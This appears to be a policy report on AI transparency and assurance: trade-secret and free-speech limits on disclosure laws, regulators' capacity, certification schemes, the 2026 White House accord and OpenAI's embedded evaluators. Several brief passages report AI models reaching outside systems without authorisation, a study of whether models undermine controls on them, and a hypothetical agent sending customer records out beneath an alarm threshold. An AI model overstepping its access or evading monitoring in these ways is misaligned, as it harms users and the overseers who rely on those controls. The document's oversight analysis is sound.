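A company may object that the records contain trade secrets. This usually limits who can see the records, but the company still has to produce them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice took this approach by requiring companies to submit disputed material to an authority or court.

Under its rules for general-purpose models, the Commission can require a company to identify each item it claims is secret, justify the claim and supply a redacted version with a short description of what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

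The same rules protect other companies' secrets when the Commission accuses a developer. Suppose a bank complains that its supplier's language model is unsafe and sends the Commission its lending rules as evidence. The developer can see a redacted version of any document that the preliminary findings mention. Normally, only outside lawyers and experts named in advance can read the full file, and they may not pass it on, so they can test the bank's evidence without the developer learning how the bank lends.

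xAI argued that AB 2013, California's law requiring a public summary of training data, violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without compensation. It said the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, which lose their value once published (Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

The trial judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own datasets too generally, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer that could show why a particular data source was secret and valuable might have a stronger claim.

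### Forced statements and free speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to make statements. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use.

| Test | Where it applies | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it |
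| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | Be reasonably related to a substantial interest without an undue burden |

The choice of test can decide the case, because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. Some judges would limit *Zauderer* to laws that correct misleading advertising.

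In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, according to the order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial but still applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under that test but hadn't shown that it was likely to win.

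That test could be hard for California to meet. xAI can argue that summaries as vague as OpenAI's do little to help consumers, but if the state demands more detail, xAI can argue that the state is asking for more than it needs.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. California argues that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed a brief supporting a relaxed test for accurate information about products (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

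The Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions suggest that facts are safer to demand than opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but it suggested that the state could require them to disclose their existing policies.

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce the part of its climate disclosure laws that requires companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably violates the First Amendment by requiring companies to report indirect emissions from suppliers and customers, or climate-related financial risks (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026)).

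By analogy, requiring a developer to list its datasets or disclose its training compute seems fairly safe from such a challenge. Requiring it to publish an assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe seems more like requiring a report on climate risk. The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois all depend on public documents about risk, so they may be more vulnerable than AB 2013.

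Keeping a report confidential reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online services to write reports on risks to children. The state would have kept the reports confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied because companies had to write them. Handing over existing records is different because the company doesn't have to say anything new.

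A legislature could therefore require a short public summary limited to facts, and give an authority confidential access to the test logs, meeting minutes and risk assessments that the developer already keeps. The public would have to trust the authority to read them properly.

### Whether anyone can check the answers

Many authorities are poorly prepared for that job. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact for supervising AI systems, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also been criticised over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI has been short of staff too.

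If 30 developers each send 1,000 pages of answers and an official reads 40 pages an hour, one person needs 750 hours to read them all, or about five months of full-time work. Verifying the answers takes much longer. The open letter to EU leaders notes that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

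The Commission can appoint outside experts, but the rules require it to consider any contracts an expert had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. If it rejected everyone with such a contract, it might have few experts to choose from.

An authority also has to know what evidence to ask for. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, who can tell it about records that a developer left out of its answer.

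Random checks can save a small authority a lot of work. Suppose a bank changed its loan model 200 times and has no approval record for 20 of those changes. An official who picks 30 changes at random and asks for their approval records has about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. The official needs a complete list of changes and should build it from the software's deployment logs. A list that the bank writes for the inspection could leave out the 20 changes that have no record.

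## How voluntary assurance differs from a legal requirement

An official with legal powers can compile a list of changes from a bank's deployment logs without the bank's consent, whereas an assessor the bank chooses to hire sees only what the bank agrees to show. Much of the assurance that AI companies offer today comes from voluntary schemes, each of which examines something different.

### What the main schemes examine

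NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sorts a company's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a loan model, a bank would name the people responsible for it, work out whom it could harm, test for that harm, and decide what to do about the results. The framework divides these functions into 72 more specific outcomes but sets no pass marks and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. If the bank finds that its model approves self-employed applicants 8 percentage points less often than employees who repay equally well, the framework allows it either to close the gap or to record that it accepts it. Nobody certifies the work, so a company that advertises that it "follows NIST" is relying on its own assessment.

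Outside bodies certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews a company uses to run its AI work. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, then returns each year for a smaller check until the certificate expires after three years. An annex lists 38 controls, including some on the origin of data, technical documentation and event logs, and the company must justify leaving any out.

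The certifier doesn't test whether the loan model is accurate or fair. A bank could follow its approval procedure perfectly and still approve a bad model. The bank also chooses which part of its organisation the certificate covers, so a certificate for its fraud department is not evidence about its lending.

The European Commission objects that the standard uses a different concept of risk, and this difference has practical consequences too. ISO defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. If a model wrongly refuses 200 reliable borrowers a year, the bank might lose very little profit, so it could rank those refusals below a server failure in a risk register built around its own objectives.

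American accountants offer a third kind of check, the *SOC 2 examination*. The company describes its system and its controls, and an accountancy firm tests those controls against criteria for security. The company can add criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For a bank's chatbot, the accountant might pick 25 software changes and check that somebody approved each one. That test wouldn't show whether the chatbot gives good mortgage advice.

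AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, covers some of this. The company behind it, AIUC, combines certification with insurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the accountants' professional body that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. It adds quarterly technical tests of the agent. Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, but an agent whose supplier updates the underlying model every three weeks would go through about four versions between tests. The tests examine how an agent behaves, so they are little help in finding out what data its model learned from.

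### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which follows the text closely, each company should put four layers of controls and audits in place:

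1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
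4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Mascellino connects the accord's language about models that hack to incidents that three signatories had disclosed, including four in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems without authorisation.

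Under the accord, an auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off when an agent sends more than 10 gigabytes of data to an outside server. If an agent sends 9 gigabytes of customer records, the alarm stays silent. The control has operated as intended, so an auditor could give it a clean report. Illinois auditors face a similar problem with frameworks that developers write themselves, but Illinois at least makes developers publish the framework and a redacted audit report, while reporting under the accord goes no further than the board.

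The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies (SpaceX now owns xAI) met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The last item is worded more softly, as each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

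Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no date applies to the audit itself. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 31 meets the deadline even if the auditor does no work until summer. The auditor may also be in place a month before the minimum standards exist.

Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow scope, and still keep the same promise as a developer that gave an unconnected firm full access. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited assessors would presumably bring it customers. Another auditor makes a similar plea in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for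 a living* (2026), and openly lists protection from being undercut by careless competitors as one of the benefits.

Their commercial interest is a good reason to be careful about the solution they propose, but anyone can check their criticism against two pages of text. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, who was not promoting audit services, also objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

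The accord could have adopted existing definitions in a paragraph. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a frontier company may not own or govern its evaluator or do other significant business with it. No payment may depend on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control.

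The signatories defend the accord as a starting point. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment.

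### What outside assessors can see at OpenAI

OpenAI has gone further than the accord's wording requires. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presents this as a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

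Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. To examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, Apollo will get selected checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of the changes OpenAI made during training. METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. An Illinois auditor has no guarantee of access to any of this.

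But in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably make an engineer hesitate to report that a manager skipped a test.

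OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In return, Apollo may explain publicly how any redaction or refusal limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers can then ask why OpenAI declined to confirm something.

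Goodfire's work with OpenAI illustrates the problem of independence. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That work may be very useful, but an outsider would want a different kind of firm to decide whether OpenAI's controls are good enough.

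### One request in four settings

Suppose somebody asks a company to show how a model was trained and changed. The answer depends on which scheme or law applies.

In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the certifier would look for a procedure for recording data sources and changes, then sample the records. If 19 of 20 sampled changes have the required approval, the certifier reports the missing one and the company has to correct it. But if the company's procedure requires approval only for "major" changes, and 15 of the 20 were minor, the certifier may have only five approvals to look for. Customers see the certificate but not the approvals, and the certificate gives them no right to ask for them.

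The accord gives a customer or official who makes the request no right to an answer. The auditor may see training records if the company counts them among its controls or grants the kind of access Apollo has. The accord's text doesn't require a list of training data or a history of changes.

The Illinois auditor can ask for the records needed to check the developer's framework, which may well include approvals for a new release. A full list of the training data would normally fall outside an audit of catastrophic risk.

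The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems come closest to meeting the request. From December 2027, an authority can demand the bank's file on how it trained and changed its loan model, along with the training data. For a general-purpose language model, the AI Office would have to use its separate powers.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | White House accord | Illinois Act | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
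| Who sets the scope | The company, within the standard | The company | The Act and the developer's framework | The law |
| Who chooses the examiner | The company | The company | The developer | The bank assesses its own loan model, and an authority can investigate |
| Who sees the result | The company and certifier; others see a certificate | The company and its board committee | The public and the state, with redactions | The authority, on request |
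| What follows failure | Correction or loss of the certificate | Correction by the company | Fines | Correction, withdrawal or fines |

Voluntary certification can involve more outside review than the law requires. An outsider has looked through an ISO-certified bank's procedures, while a bank that follows the EU's route may put a loan model into service that no outsider has examined. A bank could sensibly do both, since a certifier's yearly visits would give staff a reason to keep the file up to date.

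The difference in the last row matters most. If the bank refuses to show its certifier a training record, it may lose its certificate, but it can choose to do without one. It can't opt out of oversight by the EU authority, which can take the loan model off the market.

### The case for voluntary schemes

Voluntary schemes can start quickly. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors seven weeks after signing the accord. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but audits under it don't begin until 2028, and the first European standard for the AI Act was cited more than three years after the Commission's request. Speed matters when developers release new models every few weeks. The accord doesn't fully explain OpenAI's speed, though, because Altman had made his promise before it and OpenAI had already worked with Apollo and METR.

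A second argument is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the most serious risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, objects that there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) or even a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, likewise warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Tests written into a statute could soon be out of date, whereas a company and its evaluator can drop a useless test immediately.

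This is a good argument against putting pass marks for catastrophic risk into a statute. It is weaker against requiring records, because a developer can keep the date, version and score of each test even if experts disagree about what the score means. Immature methods are a problem for the accord too, because the auditors whom the six companies hire by 31 December will also have no agreed test for loss of control. They will also have less protection than auditors working under a legal requirement if the company dislikes their choice of test.

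The third argument is cost. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. The organisation using the system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

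Those figures leave out the cost of building a quality management system from scratch. A study for the Commission estimated that at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A small company that sells one loan-scoring system could spend more on its procedures than it charges for the product. A bank with 20 high-risk systems could spread the setup cost to less than €17,000 per system, and it probably has much of the necessary paperwork already. The estimates predate the standards that companies will have to follow, so the real costs could differ a lot.

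Voluntary assurance also costs money. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to build a management system and pay a certifier, but it can avoid those costs by not joining when certification isn't worthwhile. This is sensible for a firm whose model sorts holiday photos, but a lender with a badly documented model can also save money by staying out. Desai adds that assurance can become too expensive for smaller developers, and suggests matching expectations to the risk. The law could do that too, for example by letting small lenders use a shorter form.

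### How well companies kept earlier promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a first set of safety pledges to the White House in July 2023. Nine more companies joined later. The eight pledges included testing by outsiders, protecting model parameters from theft and publishing what models can and can't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned them into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what each company had made public.

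In the published version of the study, the 16 companies score 54% on average. OpenAI scores highest, at 83.3%, but Wang and colleagues found that part of its promise lacked public evidence. The 2025 version reports an average of 17% for protecting model parameters, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its parameters unprotected, because the study could score only public information. But a customer checking whether a company had kept this promise would also have had only public information. The companies could have let an auditor inspect their security and publish a conclusion without revealing the details.

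At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four others signed later. By METR's count, 12 companies had published a framework by March 2025 and eight had not, even though publication is easy to verify.

The wording of the promises is partly to blame. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* called the 2023 White House commitments vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They were to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect, which in the United States could have meant indefinitely. The dates set in December give the new accord better timelines, but it still has no enforcement. It also has fewer members, and Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among its six signatories.

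A legislature gains little by turning a voluntary pledge into a statute if nobody checks compliance, as New York City's hiring-audit law showed. But a government can apply a legal duty to every company, including those that would never have signed the pledge, and can hire inspectors later to enforce it.

### How a voluntary scheme acquires force

A voluntary scheme becomes mandatory in practice when a company can't sell without it. If a city requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from anyone bidding to supply its benefits chatbot, a developer is still free to skip the audit but can't bid for the contract. The city can also require the winner to keep the certificate, report its suspension within five days and accept termination of the contract if the certificate lapses, so an adverse finding by the certifier could lead to the company losing the contract.

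Contracts can also require what a voluntary scheme leaves out. A bank can ask its language model supplier for a SOC 2 report and also demand 30 days' notice of each new model version, a summary of what changed, and access to the logs. Supervisors add to the pressure. Canada's, for example, doesn't excuse banks whose suppliers won't share documents. These rights depend on bargaining power. A bank that spends €20 million a year with a supplier may get all of them, while a charity on a €20 monthly plan gets the standard terms. An applicant whom the bank refuses isn't a party to the contract and normally can't enforce it.

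Insurers can apply similar pressure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A company that wants the cover back may have to show evidence of testing. Suppose a bank's AI customer-service agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a €5 million loss, an expected payout of €50,000 a year for the insurer. If quarterly tests halve that chance, the insurer could cut the premium by up to €25,000. If the tests cost €15,000, the bank has a financial reason to run them. It also has a reason to report the results honestly, because an insurer can often refuse to pay a customer who lied in the application.

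However, an insurer cares about the losses it would have to pay for. A model that wrongly denies loans to 200 people may cost the insurer nothing if none of them sues. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer has no reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 million or $10 billion. Insurance is therefore most useful for harms that are large enough to produce claims but small enough for an insurer to cover.

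Laws against false claims can make even an unenforceable promise risky to break. When the first White House pledges appeared in 2023, Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over deceptive practices against a company that broke them. The promised tests would also generate documents that the agency could use as evidence. If a developer announces that an independent auditor is monitoring its models, but the auditor owns shares in the developer, the FTC could question whether the announcement misled customers.

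False claims made to investors or governments can lead to legal liability. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim about its safety controls to get paid under a federal contract can be liable for three times the government's losses.

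All of these laws apply only to statements specific enough to be false, such as "We retested all 40 safeguards in March." A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a vaguer statement, such as "we are committed to responsible AI." The accord's signatories "will aim" to hold board reviews by 31 January, and that wording would be hard to use in court. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is more specific, because a company either did it or didn't.

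Legislators can also copy a voluntary scheme into law or reward companies for following it. Texas already rewards companies for following NIST's guidance. According to the accord, codifying its steps may make sense over time. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would write several state laws, including the Illinois Act, into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A developer may prefer one federal duty to several state ones, and it has less to fear from a rule that also binds its competitors.

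To codify the accord, Congress would need definite standards to write into law. The six companies' minimum standards are due on 31 January 2027, but the White House statement doesn't commit the companies to publishing them. If the standards stay private, legislators will have to ask the companies what they agreed to do.
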